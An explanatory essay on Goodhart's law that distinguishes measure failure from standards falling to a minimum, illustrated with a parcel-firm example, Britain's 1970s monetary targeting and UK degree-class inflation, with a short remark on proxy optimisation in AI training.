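# Goodhart's law: measures that fail under pressure and standards that sink to the minimum

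## What Goodhart's law says, and the two ideas that share its name

Goodhart's law is an adage best known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to schools, hospitals, universities and companies, and AI researchers apply it to the training of their systems.

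People often care about something that is hard to measure and count something easier instead. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citations for good research. Counting alone is mostly harmless, but problems start when a reward depends on the count. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to raise the scores, which is not quite the same as a reason to educate.

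The same name is sometimes used for a different complaint, that a standard set as a minimum becomes the norm. If a rule requires delivery within 48 hours, a service that used to take 24 will soon take 47. The measure can still be accurate in this case, because deliveries really are taking longer. The two complaints are easy to confuse because both are about disappointment after somebody sets a target, and "ceases to be good" is vague enough to cover either. But they have different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for the other.

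### Three wordings

Set side by side, the wordings are these:

1. Goodhart, in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".
2. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in 1997, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".
3. The minimum-threshold form, which seems to have no settled wording and no known author: a quality that has to reach a required level sinks until it only just reaches it.

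Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical regularity, which is a relationship between two quantities. He had in mind the amount of money in an economy and the incomes and prices that seemed to move with it. When the relationship collapses, one quantity is no longer a guide to the other, but neither has necessarily got worse. Strathern's sentence is about a single measure, which becomes worse as a measure. The minimum-threshold form claims that a level of performance drops, for example that the post gets slower or a hospital ward gets dirtier.

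The nearest thing to a scholarly statement of the minimum-threshold form is in *What's measured is what matters*, a study of English health care targets by Bevan and Hood (2006). They point out that a target gives those who already do better than it a perverse incentive "to allow their performance to deteriorate to the standard". They call this a threshold effect, not Goodhart's law, which they quote separately when they discuss how people behave once they know their data will be used to control them.

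Writers disagree about how much Strathern's sentence differs from Goodhart's. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his 1975 remark a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that Strathern "restated the same concept". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge applied mathematician, thinks her version is more succinct and more general. Dan Davies thinks it is too general to be true. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, he notes that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. Similarly, a campaign to wipe out smallpox can target the number of infections without spoiling that number as a sign of progress. On Davies's reading, the law applies only to proxies, which are numbers that people use because they once moved together with the thing they wanted. He adds, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*,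 that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which started modern inflation targeting, and so can hardly have been against targets as such.

One reader commented on that post that nobody counts smallpox cases themselves. Officials count detected or reported cases, and they could lower the number detected just by testing less. This seems right, and it means that the line between a proxy and the thing itself is less sharp than Davies makes it. But it doesn't make Strathern's sentence universally true, because some numbers are much closer than others to what people want, and are correspondingly harder to separate from it. Perhaps the best way to reconcile Strathern's sentence with Goodhart's is to specify what a good measure is a good measure *of*. Strathern's sentence is then about a relationship between two things, as Goodhart's is. The minimum-threshold form can't be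 reconciled with Goodhart's in this way.

Goodhart did not write the popular wording of the law, although authors still often cite his 1975 paper for it, as Neth does. The version about examinations is also often wrongly attributed to that paper. It is a later restatement from Strathern's article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) on audit in British universities, where it concerns classes of degree.

### A delivery firm

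Suppose a parcel firm has three depots, North, Middle and South, and its head office wants customers to get their parcels promptly. Prompt delivery is the **true goal**, meaning what the person setting the measure wants, whether or not anybody can measure it. Head office cannot watch every delivery, so drivers scan each parcel as they hand it over, and a computer averages the hours from collection to delivery. That average is a **measure**, or proxy, which is an observable number that stands for the true goal.

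For a year, head office only looks at the figures. North averages 24 hours, Middle 30 and South 36. Customer complaints follow the same order, with the fewest at North and the most at South. The average therefore has good **discrimination**, which is how well a mark or measure separates better performers from worse ones.

Then head office starts to pay a bonus for a low average. The measure is now a **target**, a measure with reward, punishment or control attached to it. North's drivers go on scanning at the door. Middle's drivers take to scanning as they load the van in the morning, on average six hours early. South's drivers scan the evening before, fourteen hours early. The computer now shows 24 hours for North, 24 for Middle and 22 for South, so the slowest depot collects the largest bonus. What Middle and South have done is **gaming**: improving a measure by means that do not serve the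 true goal. (Bevan and Hood use the word a little more widely, so that it also takes in letting performance slide wherever no target applies. They mention a real case that came up in the British election campaign of 2005. English family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and in many places patients found that they could not book an appointment any further ahead than that.)

Every parcel in this story still arrives when it did before, and a survey of customers would find the same delivery times of 24, 30 and 36 hours. But head office can no longer tell which depot needs help. A measure can therefore fail while performance holds up, though accounts of Goodhart's law often assume that performance got worse. It may well get worse. If the drivers had saved time by throwing parcels over hedges, the average would have improved and the customers would have suffered. Whether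 performance fell has to be checked separately from whether the measure failed.

Head office now changes the system. It has each customer confirm receipt by phone, which stamps the time automatically, and it drops the bonus. Instead it fines a depot for every parcel that takes more than 48 hours, and pays nothing extra for a parcel that takes less. The 48 hours are a **minimum threshold**, a level that a performer must reach, with no further credit for exceeding it. (It is a maximum of hours, but a minimum of service.)

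North's manager realizes that sending out a half-empty van every day is expensive and that the firm no longer pays for the extra speed. So North holds parcels back until it has a full load, and its average time rises from 24 hours to 45. Nobody falsifies anything. The clock is a more accurate measure than it was under the bonus, and head office can see from it, to the minute, how much slower the service has become.

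The new rule gave North a reason to slow down because speed costs money and deliveries faster than the limit earn nothing extra. Under the bonus, an honest depot gained as much by going from 25 hours to 24 as from 49 to 48, so North had no such reason. The limit also pushed South to speed up, and some country parcels that used to take 60 hours now arrive in 47. Bevan and Hood include this upward pressure in their account of threshold effects, and if a firm has many depots like South and few like North, its customers might be better off overall. We would also need evidence that people act on the incentive to slacken, since a manager at North who took pride in a daily van might not.

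### Telling the two apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* on how ambiguous the term has become, provide notation that makes the difference more exact. For any state of the world *s*, let *G*(*s*) be how well that state meets the true goal and *M*(*s*) the value of the proxy. The person in charge does not know enough to act on *G* and so acts on *M*, for instance by accepting only states where *M*(*s*) ≥ *c*, for some cut-off *c*. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation, the effort to push the proxy up, makes the statistical relationship between *G* and *M* collapse.

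**Measure failure** is a change in the relationship between *G* and *M*. Under the bonus, a good recorded average was no longer associated with prompt delivery. **Falling to the minimum** is a change in *M* itself, in which values that were well above *c* drop to just above it. Let *M* be the negative of the number of hours, so that higher is better, and let *c* be −48. North's *M* fell from −24 to −45. The relationship between *G* and *M* may stay the same, in which case *G* falls too.

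The two ideas are not always so easy to separate. Suppose the directors never see the hours, only a monthly report of the share of parcels delivered inside the limit. Before the fines, the share might have been 99 per cent at North, 96 at Middle and 90 at South, which is the true order of the depots. Afterwards it is close to 100 per cent everywhere, and the directors can no longer tell from it which depot is fast, or that the fast one has slowed down. By Strathern's wording, the monthly share has ceased to be a good measure. The vans and the delays are the same as when the directors saw the hours, but the measure is now the share. Some disputes over whether a case is "really" Goodhart's law are probably of this kind, and can be settled by saying which number is meant and what it was supposed to stand for.

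The distinction also matters for remedies. Phone confirmation stopped early scanning but did not stop North from holding back parcels. Rewarding North for every hour saved would give it a reason to send the daily van again, but would also bring back early scanning if head office still relied on the drivers' own scans.

In writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, Goodhart's law usually means measure failure. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says that a proxy for some value stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. This matters in practice because developers choose much of what their systems do through **selection by score**, which means keeping or reinforcing the outputs or behaviours that a scoring procedure rates highly. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes one of the simplest ways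 to do this, in which a model produces several answers and the one that scores highest on the proxy is kept.

Selecting AI behaviour for its high score seems to resemble the bonus more than the fine, because a higher score always beats a lower one. But no score covers everything people want from an answer, and a quality that earns no credit is in roughly the same position as North's daily van. Developers can also set pass marks, which create an explicit threshold. When people select for high scores, does the score stop being a guide to what they wanted, or does the behaviour sink to the least they will accept?

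## How a monetary relationship broke down when it was used for control

Goodhart's own case concerned the amount of money in the British economy. He joined the Bank of England in 1968 and helped to estimate a relationship between money and incomes that looked steady enough to guide policy. Within a couple of years, the relationship no longer fitted the data. Unlike most stories people now tell about his law, this one involved no league tables, and at least at first, nobody was trying to make a number look good.

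### Why central banks wanted a target for money

A central bank that wants low inflation cannot set prices itself. It can change interest rates or restrict bank lending, but these affect prices slowly and indirectly. The bank would therefore benefit from an intermediate target, which it can influence fairly directly and which moves with the outcomes it cares about. In the early 1970s the favourite candidate was the **money supply**, the total of cash and bank deposits that people and firms hold.

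What counts as money is partly a matter of choice. Narrow money, or M1, consists of cash and current accounts, which people hold mainly to make payments. Broad money, or M3, adds deposits that earn interest, including the very large ones that companies place with banks for a few months at a time. Each such total is a **monetary aggregate**. In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal income, and hence with inflation. (Nominal income is income in current pounds, so it rises if people produce more and also if prices go up.)

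The simplest way to express the relationship between money and income is **velocity**, which is nominal income divided by the money supply. If income is 300 and money is 100, velocity is 3. Money times velocity equals income by definition, so the equation is useful for policy only if velocity is predictable. If velocity stays at 3, a central bank that keeps money at 100 will also keep income at 300.

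Everyone expected velocity to vary somewhat. Money in a current account earns little or nothing, so when other assets pay more, people try to hold less of it, and velocity rises. Policymakers therefore wanted to know how much money people would choose to hold in given circumstances. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1972 Bank of England paper, Price examined whether people's money holdings grow faster or slower than their real incomes, and how much those holdings change when other assets pay more.

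A **demand-for-money equation** is an attempt to answer such questions from past data. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 sequel with the same main title, started from *D*, the amount of money people would like to hold:

ln *D*ₜ = *a*₀ + *a*₁ ln *Y*ₜ + *a*₂ ln *P*ₜ + *a*₃ ln(1 + *r*ₜ)

Here *Y* is real income, *P* the price level and *r* the interest rate on competing assets. The logarithms turn *a*₁ and *a*₂ into percentage responses. People do not adjust their holdings all at once, so Hacche assumed that in each quarter they close a fixed fraction, 1 − *γ*, of the gap between the money they have and the money they want:

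ln *M*ₜ − ln *M*ₜ₋₁ = (1 − *γ*)(ln *D*ₜ − ln *M*ₜ₋₁)

Hacche's estimates for M3 between 1963 and 1971 imply that each quarter people closed about 36 per cent of the gap between the money they held and the money they wanted to hold. They also imply that a 1 per cent rise in real income raised M3 by 0.16 per cent in the same quarter and by 0.45 per cent eventually. The income effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hacche attributes this to using quarterly changes instead of levels, but the relationship was perhaps never quite as firm as people hoped. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett had found quite a stable relationship in 1970, as Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker recount in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), and Price had concluded that such equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

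### The reform of 1971

For years the authorities had put ceilings on bank lending, and the clearing banks, the big high-street banks, had agreed among themselves on interest rates, all paying 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's own rate on deposit accounts. The reform of September 1971, Competition and Credit Control, ended both arrangements and required every bank to hold reserve assets worth at least 12.5 per cent of its main deposits. The stable equations were part of the case for the reform. If people's demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could manage money through interest rates, without lending ceilings.

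The equations, however, were based on the years when the ceilings and the agreement were in force. Once free of them, the banks competed, as the reform intended. They bid for very large deposits at market rates, and the clearing banks began to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for such deposits, in their own names. The value of certificates held by the public and companies rose from about £420 million in the autumn of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. A company treasurer who might have lent spare cash to a local council now had good reason to put it in a bank. This moved the cash from an asset outside M3 to one inside it, though the company spent no more than before.

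Overdraft rates adjusted more slowly than market rates, so at times a company with good credit could borrow from its bank and redeposit the money at a higher rate than it paid on the loan. This "round tripping" inflated both bank loans and bank deposits.

Hacche checked the old equations against the ten quarters from the end of 1971 to early 1974. The test was lenient because each forecast started from the true figure for the previous quarter. Even so, M3 grew faster than the equation predicted in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. For M1, errors that large occurred in only two quarters. Over roughly the same period, M1 rose by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent, and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 per cent.

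The economists Artis and Lewis offered a rival explanation. They argued that the demand for money had not changed, and that people had more money than they wanted because too much had been created. Hacche objected that there was no such excess of M1, and that companies supposedly holding too much money were keen to borrow more. These are good objections, but inflation rose steeply in the following years, and many monetarists took this as evidence that the surge in M3 had mattered. Hacche's own explanation did reasonably well. The equation fitted better when he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, but the long-run response of M3 to income rose from about a half to about one, so the new equation hardly restored the old relationship.

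### Controls on deposits

In December 1973 the authorities introduced a scheme, soon called the corset, to slow the growth of broad money more directly. They applied it in three spells up to June 1980. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) explains that a bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a permitted rate had to deposit money with the Bank of England at no interest. From late 1974 the amount was 5 per cent of any excess growth up to 3 per cent, 25 per cent of the part between 3 and 5 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. A bank that went far over the limit could lose money on its extra lending.

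An invented example shows how such a control can affect a statistical relationship. Suppose a country has money of 100 and income of 300, and velocity has stayed close to 3 for years. The central bank concludes that it can hold income at 300 by holding money at 100, so it penalises banks whose deposits grow. One bank's customers include a builder with an overdraft of 10 and a brewer with 10 on deposit. The bank suggests that the builder write a bill, a promise to pay in three months, which the bank then guarantees. The brewer withdraws the 10 to buy the bill, and the builder uses the money to pay off the overdraft.

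The builder still has credit, the brewer still has a safe asset, and the bank can charge a fee for guaranteeing the bill. But a bill does not count as a deposit, so the money supply is now 90. Neither customer has changed their spending plans, so income is still 300 and velocity is 300 ÷ 90, or 3.33. Officials who keep multiplying by 3 will believe that income has dropped to 270. If they then let money grow back to 100, and velocity stays at 3.33, income will rise to 333.

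| | Money counted | Actual income | Velocity | Income expected at a velocity of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 300 | 3.00 | 300 |
| 10 moves out of deposits | 90 | 300 | 3.33 | 270 |
| 10 moves into deposits instead | 110 | 300 | 2.73 | 330 |

Britain had both kinds of movement. After the 1971 reform, funds moved into deposits and the velocity of M3 fell, as in the bottom row. Under the corset, business moved back out of the banks, and bankers called the bills that ended up outside the banking system the "bill leak". *Pears Cyclopaedia*, which McIntyre quotes, gives the underlying reason, which is that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". The Bank of England judged that the corset had largely contained the growth of big deposits but had tended to divert banking business elsewhere. After the government abolished exchange controls in October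 1979, British customers could also use banks abroad, and the authorities ended the scheme the next summer. Much of the business then came back, and broad money rose by nearly 5 per cent in a single month, more than twice what Bank staff had predicted.

Unlike the bill leak, which kept a number down without restraining credit or spending, the surge in deposits after 1971 was not gaming. Banks and companies were responding to better interest rates, as the reform's designers intended. M3 was still an accurate count of everything within its definition, but it was no longer a good guide to income.

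The relationship between money and income failed because funds moved into or out of the measured total without a matching change in spending, not because some quality sank to a required minimum. The British system did contain required levels, such as 12.5 per cent for reserve assets, and the corset allowed deposits to grow by a certain amount without penalty. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law also applies to financial regulation, where capital requirements do set a minimum for banks, but that is a later use of the idea.

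### A joke in Sydney

Goodhart had two papers in the volumes from a July 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street" and "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Later writers do not always make clear which one contains the famous sentence. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists both papers and notes that the first reference to the law is in "Problems of Monetary Management". The bibliography dates the volumes to 1976, while library catalogues list that paper under 1975, the year of the conference.

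Most people who look the sentence up find it in a reprint, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a chapter of his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*. The chapter describes the experience of running the 1971 system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Sources disagree about the sentence's wording. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry refers readers to the 1984 book for the milder version, which is easier to defend, in which a regularity "will tend to collapse". Hartmann and colleagues cite page 96 of the same book for a version in which the regularity "will collapse" whenever a government relies on it for control.

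Goodhart says that his law rested on "just some limited empirical observation" and that other people turned it into a serious part of social science, including Chrystal and Mizen, who wrote a history of the law in 2003. He had observed that by 1975 the relationships between money and income had broken down in many countries. Some loosening was to be expected after an oil shock, a burst of inflation and a property boom and bust, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the monetary aggregates that countries had chosen as their targets.

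It is unclear how much this observation proves. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010), a memoir by an economist who worked under Goodhart at the Bank, dates the first published targets to late 1974 in West Germany, 1975 in the United States, Switzerland and Canada, and July 1976 in Britain. In July 1975, therefore, Britain had no published targets, and those elsewhere were too new to have done much damage. *The long road to 1981*, a history based on official papers, finds that the British authorities were very reluctant to take monetary targets seriously in the decade after 1968. Goodhart must be using "target" loosely, to mean the aggregate that a central bank preferred to watch and base its decisions on.

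How central banks chose their aggregates might explain part of what he saw. If officials pick the aggregate with the best record, some of that record will be luck, which will not last. But this would only bring the chosen aggregate back to the level of the others, not make it the worst. In Britain the more likely reason is that M3 included the deposits for which the 1971 reform let banks compete. M1 excluded them and held up better. Richard Coghlan's *A transactions demand for money* (1978) acknowledged an apparent breakdown since about 1972 in all the earlier equations, but Hotson reports that Coghlan's work showed reasonably stable relationships for M1 through the 1970s.

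The British experience up to 1975 is good evidence that a relationship observed under one set of rules may not hold after the rules change, but weaker evidence that setting a target for a number makes it a worse measure. Popular retellings tend to miss this distinction. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, for instance, describes bankers putting in extra effort, or interpreting their work a little differently, to please their superiors and meet the target, but Hacche's evidence shows no such behaviour.

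### What the 1980s added

Margaret Thatcher's government made monetary targets famous, and people often connect Goodhart's law with its failures. *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law* (Takeda and Ueda, 2005) quotes an economics textbook by Bradford DeLong that mentions the law while explaining how "political monetarism" crashed in the early 1980s. The Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining Goodhart's Law* recalls clever people using the law to mock the government's targets. Goodhart had already stated it nearly four years before Thatcher took office.

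By the time Britain published a target for broad money, the statistical relationship had broken down, and the Bank's economists knew it. Hotson says it was clear from the start that no statistical model of M3 was fit for policy, and according to an internal note from 1977, no "simple, single equation" for it could be found. The targets were largely political, meant to calm the financial markets and, in Hotson's words, "to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies".

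In 1980 the Conservatives went further and set targets for several years ahead in a Medium-Term Financial Strategy. Three months later they cut interest rates, even though broad money was growing too fast, because they accepted that policy was already tight enough. Money kept overshooting its targets while inflation fell, the opposite of what anyone assuming a steady velocity would have forecast. Deregulation again brought business back to the banks, which disrupted both the old type of equation and a new, more elaborate model that Goodhart had asked his staff to build. Hotson admits he had "a touching faith" in better statistical technique, and thinks he and his colleagues should have been more wary after 1971. Britain stopped publishing monetary targets in 1987.

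Other countries did little better. In a review for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Argy, Brennan and Stevens found that central banks often missed their targets and that most had changed the aggregate at least once. Two had dropped targets altogether by the mid-1980s. In his account of 1975, Goodhart includes a line that Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reportedly said: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Canada only began publishing targets that year, so the remark must date from this later period.

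The 1980s gave a second, more public example of the law when the relationship failed with official targets in place. This was not a clean test, because the relationship had already broken down before the targets were introduced. Hotson mentions one equation that held up better than the rest. It related the demand for banknotes to consumer spending, and the Bank used it to tell its printing works in Essex how many notes to print, not to steer the economy.

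### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published a more systematic version of a similar idea. As Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the statistical relationships that economists find in past data depend on how people behaved, which depended partly on the policies then in force. If the policy changes, the behaviour may change, and the relationship with it, so economists cannot use the relationship to predict what a different policy would do. The 1971 reform is almost a textbook case, because an equation from the years of lending ceilings was used as a reason to abolish them.

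Steele uses wedding rings as an example. Ring sales might well predict births a year or so later, but a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting those sales would fail, since couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. This differs slightly from the monetary case, because rings never caused births under any policy. With money the causes are harder to separate, and economists still argued about them long after 1975.

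Steele considers Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, because Lucas allows that economists can still forecast if they can model how sensible people would respond to a new policy and build on whatever would stay the same. Taylor took a similar approach in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*. His equation for British broad money covers 1964 to 1985, includes the interest rate on the new high-interest chequing accounts, and shows no sign of a break from the 1971 reform. It also forecasts the early 1980s well. Perhaps only equations that left something out broke down. However, Taylor could include the new accounts because he knew about them, whereas an official in 1971 could not have included the interest rate on a kind of account that no bank yet offered.

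Goodhart thinks that his law contains the core of Lucas's point and is also "rather more general". In the Lucas critique, the people subject to a policy adapt. Goodhart adds that the authorities adapt too. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation that they see. With the corset, for example, the Bank of England conceded that lending through channels it did not control might, in an economic sense, have partly offset the effect on the recorded aggregates. A minister who wanted a good monthly figure had little reason to object to that lending. This doesn't show that anyone ignored manipulation, but it does mean that the person who sets a target is not always a neutral judge of whether the measure still works.

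### Does the law reach direct measures?

The use of M3 as a target fits Dan Davies's argument that Goodhart's law applies only to proxies. Governments want steady prices, not a particular size of M3 for its own sake, and M3 was useful only as long as the two moved together. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies also exempts the resources people have to spend, so the law applies only to measures that fall between those resources and the desired result. When critics accuse teachers of teaching to the test, he would say the problem is "not testing the right thing". He would prefer to tell a department what result is wanted and how much it may spend, then leave it alone, but he concedes that very few managers have subordinates they can trust that far.

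If Davies is right, a central bank with an inflation target should have little trouble with Goodhart's law, and Goodhart's support for such targets fits this reading. Yet readers of the post pointed out that a consumer price index is also an indirect and very imperfect measure. One wondered whether even the link between 2 per cent inflation and a good economy might be weakening under the pressure of control. CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, from a university forecasting centre, notes that interest rates take so long to work that a central bank has to estimate inflation one or two years ahead, and that accurate forecasts have proved difficult. A bank that aims directly at inflation therefore still needs intermediate indicators to decide what to do today, and those can fail as M3 did. Goodhart (2006) himself asked whether his law could make sense of inflation in the euro area.

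A price index may be indirect, but it is a safer target than M3. A bank can change M3 without changing spending simply by arranging a bill with a willing customer. A price index is harder to change on its own, provided that someone other than the central bank compiles it. One of Davies's readers argues that a central bank can reasonably answer for the inflation figures but should not produce them.

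## How an examination grade stops telling students apart

British universities produce the figures people use to judge them. They teach the students, mark most of the work and decide each student's class of degree. Goodhart's law got its popular wording in this setting, from two scholars interested in how institutions came to hold people to account.

Keith Hoskin's 1996 chapter, *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gives the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits this paraphrase to Hoskin. Hoskin called the law "one of the overriding laws of our times". He thought it followed from accountability itself, which he regarded as a modern invention first put into words in Britain around 1800.

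Marilyn Strathern took up the law a year later in *'Improving ratings'*, where she traces the marking of students back to eighteenth-century Cambridge. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes her account of a 1792 proposal that examiners give every answer a number, so that they could rank candidates and declare the best "Number One". Strathern adds that once people could measure performance, they could also set targets for it, and she calls the result "a new morality of attainment". Marks now stood for what students ought to do as well as what they had done.

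Most of her article is about auditing universities, not students. She observes that official reviews had begun to assess a department's arrangements for teaching and its "research culture", which she compares to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils. In *Missing the target*, a letter to a newspaper that spring, Strathern (1997) complained that performance indicators "themselves generate activities", because universities pour resources into meeting them. That objection is about the resources that targets consume, while her remark about examination grades makes a narrower and rather different point.

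### What a 2.1 is

British universities sort honours degrees into classes. *A degree of uncertainty* (Richmond, 2018), a report for the think tank Reform, dates this system to 1918. An overall mark of 70 per cent or more normally earns a first, 60 to 69 an upper second (2.1 or 2:1), 50 to 59 a lower second (2.2), and 40 to 49 a third. Official statistics often combine firsts and 2.1s as "upper degrees", so 60 is the most important boundary.

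Straight after the famous sentence about measures and targets, Strathern writes that the more a 2.1 "becomes an expectation, the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". A 2.1 is probably an expectation in two senses, since tutors predict that most students will get one and employers ask for one. Her complaint is only that the grade separates students less well than it did. She does not mention cheating or say that students know less. She also treats the loss as a matter of degree, whereas the sentence about targets says that a measure "ceases" to be good, as if this happened all at once.

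### How much a grade can tell an employer

Suppose ten students finish a course with these marks:

46, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 71

Five of them have at least a 2.1. The next year the university hires a better lecturer, and ten otherwise similar students each score eight marks more:

54, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 79

Now nine of them have at least a 2.1. They have all learned more than their predecessors, and nobody has cheated. But an employer who checks only whether applicants have at least a 2.1 could split the first group in half, and can distinguish only one person in the second group from the other nine.

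Information theory puts a number on this loss. If an event has probability *p*, learning that it happened gives log₂(1/*p*) **bits** of information, so unlikely news is worth more. The average information from learning whether or not a student reached the grade is:

*H*(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

When half the students reach a grade, learning whether a student reached it gives 1 bit of information. When 90 per cent reach it, learning that a student did gives only 0.15 bits, and learning that a student did not gives 3.32. Only one student in ten misses the grade, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If everyone reached the grade, it would give no information.

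These figures are upper limits on how much the grade can reveal about ability. A university that awarded 2.1s by tossing a coin would also produce 1 bit per student, but its grades would reveal nothing about ability. The average also doesn't reflect differences in what employers need. An employer who mainly wants to avoid the weakest tenth of graduates is better off with the second year's grades, which identify exactly that tenth.

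When British companies moved money into bank deposits after 1971, the link between the money supply and income broke, and anyone who relied on the old link made bad forecasts. In the examination example, by contrast, a mark of 60 stands for the same knowledge in both years. The grade is still as good a sign that a student has reached a certain standard, but it is a much worse sign of how the student compares with the rest of the year, because so few students are now on the other side of the line. The marks out of 100 still rank all ten students, so an employer who could see them could compare the students as well as before.

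Now suppose there was no better lecturer, and the examiners instead added eight marks to everybody's total. The two lists would look the same. The employer would lose the same ability to tell applicants apart, but a 60 would also stand for less knowledge than before.

### The share of upper degrees

The real figures moved in the direction Strathern described. Richmond gives the share of students with each class in 1995, and UKSCQA's *Degree Classification*, a report for the committee that oversees quality assessment in British universities, covers the decade to 2016–17. The other figures are the regulator's, for UK students at English universities. FE News' *14% of first class degree attainment unexplained* reports them up to 2017–18, and Research Professional News and BBC News' *Top degrees fall for the first time in a decade* report them for the pandemic and just after it. The last column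 applies the formula above to the share of students with at least a 2.1.

| Year | Universities | Firsts | At least a 2.1 | Bits from knowing who has at least a 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | UK | 7% | 47% | 1.00 |
| 2007–08 | UK | 13% | 61% | 0.96 |
| 2016–17 | UK | 26% | 75% | 0.81 |
| 2010–11 | England | 16% | 67% | 0.91 |
| 2017–18 | England | 29% | 79% | 0.74 |
| 2020–21 | England | 37.4% | 83.7% | 0.64 |
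| 2021–22 | England | 32.8% | 79.6% | 0.73 |

The share of firsts in England then fell further, to 29.6 per cent in 2022–23 and 28.8 per cent in 2023–24, according to the Office for Students' *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*. The fall may have ended. Across the whole UK, firsts rose by one percentage point to 30 per cent of first degrees in 2024–25, according to official statistics quoted in Accommodation for Students' *New statistics for 2024/25 academic year show overall decrease in student numbers*.

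Some universities are already close to the invented example. In the University of Bath's *Attainment of 2023-24 and 2024-25 qualifiers*, 93.6 per cent of women and 87.4 per cent of men graduating in 2024–25 had at least a 2.1. UKSCQA found that the share of graduates with at least a 2.1 ranged from 52 to 94 per cent across universities in 2016–17, but the shares at the middle half of universities had moved closer together since 2010–11. The share was therefore becoming less useful for telling universities apart too, at least those around the middle.

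Degree classes as a whole can still tell students apart, even if the 2.1 does so less well. Firsts were rare in 1995, but by 2017 about a quarter of students had one, so employers could use it to divide the large group at the top. Sorting graduates into firsts, 2.1s and everything lower gave about 1.28 bits of information per student in 1995 and 1.51 in 2017. This comparison slightly favours 2017, because the undivided group at the bottom was much larger in 1995. Strathern was right about the 2.1, but the boundary between a 2.1 and a first seems to have taken over part of its role in distinguishing students. That boundary could also become less useful if firsts became normal.

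### Better learning, easier marking or new rules

Ministers have tended to call the rise grade inflation, meaning that grades went up without a matching rise in achievement. Universities point out that students may really have improved. UKSCQA thinks both have happened and that it is very hard to tell how much each contributed, because that would require knowing what today's students would have scored under the old standards.

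*Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026), from the Office for Students, the regulator for England, describes a statistical model that estimates how much of the change in grades since 2010–11 comes from differences in students' earlier results and in the subjects they study. For 2023–24, the model left nearly 40 per cent of top grades "unexplained". This category covers the effects of anything left out of the model, including good teaching and hard work, though the word sounds like an accusation. The National Union of Students has said that it regrets the doubts cast on students' achievements. The regulator accepts, in *Proportion of top grades falls to pre-pandemic levels*, that better teaching and learning could account for some of the increase.

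The pandemic gives better evidence of why firsts became more common. Wonkhe, a higher education website, describes the "no detriment" policies that universities adopted in 2020. Some guaranteed students a class no lower than their earlier marks indicated, others let them choose their best marks, and some ignored the affected courses. The share of firsts rose to 37.4 per cent and fell back below 29 per cent within three years. Students are unlikely to have learned so much more during the lockdowns and then so much less, so at least this part of the rise was probably due to the way universities assessed them.

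Universities' rules for combining marks into a degree class also differ in ordinary years. Wonkhe gives the example of a student with marks of 75, 75, 75, 75, 55 and 55. The average is 68.3, a 2.1, but at a university that drops the two lowest marks it is 75, a first. Other universities calculate the result in several ways and award the highest, or move up students just below a boundary. Wonkhe roughly estimates that such rules together could raise 15 to 25 per cent of students by one class, compared with a single calculation that counts all marks equally. Richmond reports that about half of universities had changed their rules within five years to avoid disadvantaging their students relative to those at similar institutions.

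There is a reasonable case for each of these rules. One bad term, perhaps because of illness or long working hours, need not determine the grade for three years of work, and a mark of 69.6 is barely better than 69.4. The Office for Students says that dropping the lowest marks overlooks evidence of what a student achieved. It has moved to end that practice, along with "best of" calculations, and told universities still using either by 31 July 2026 to report themselves.

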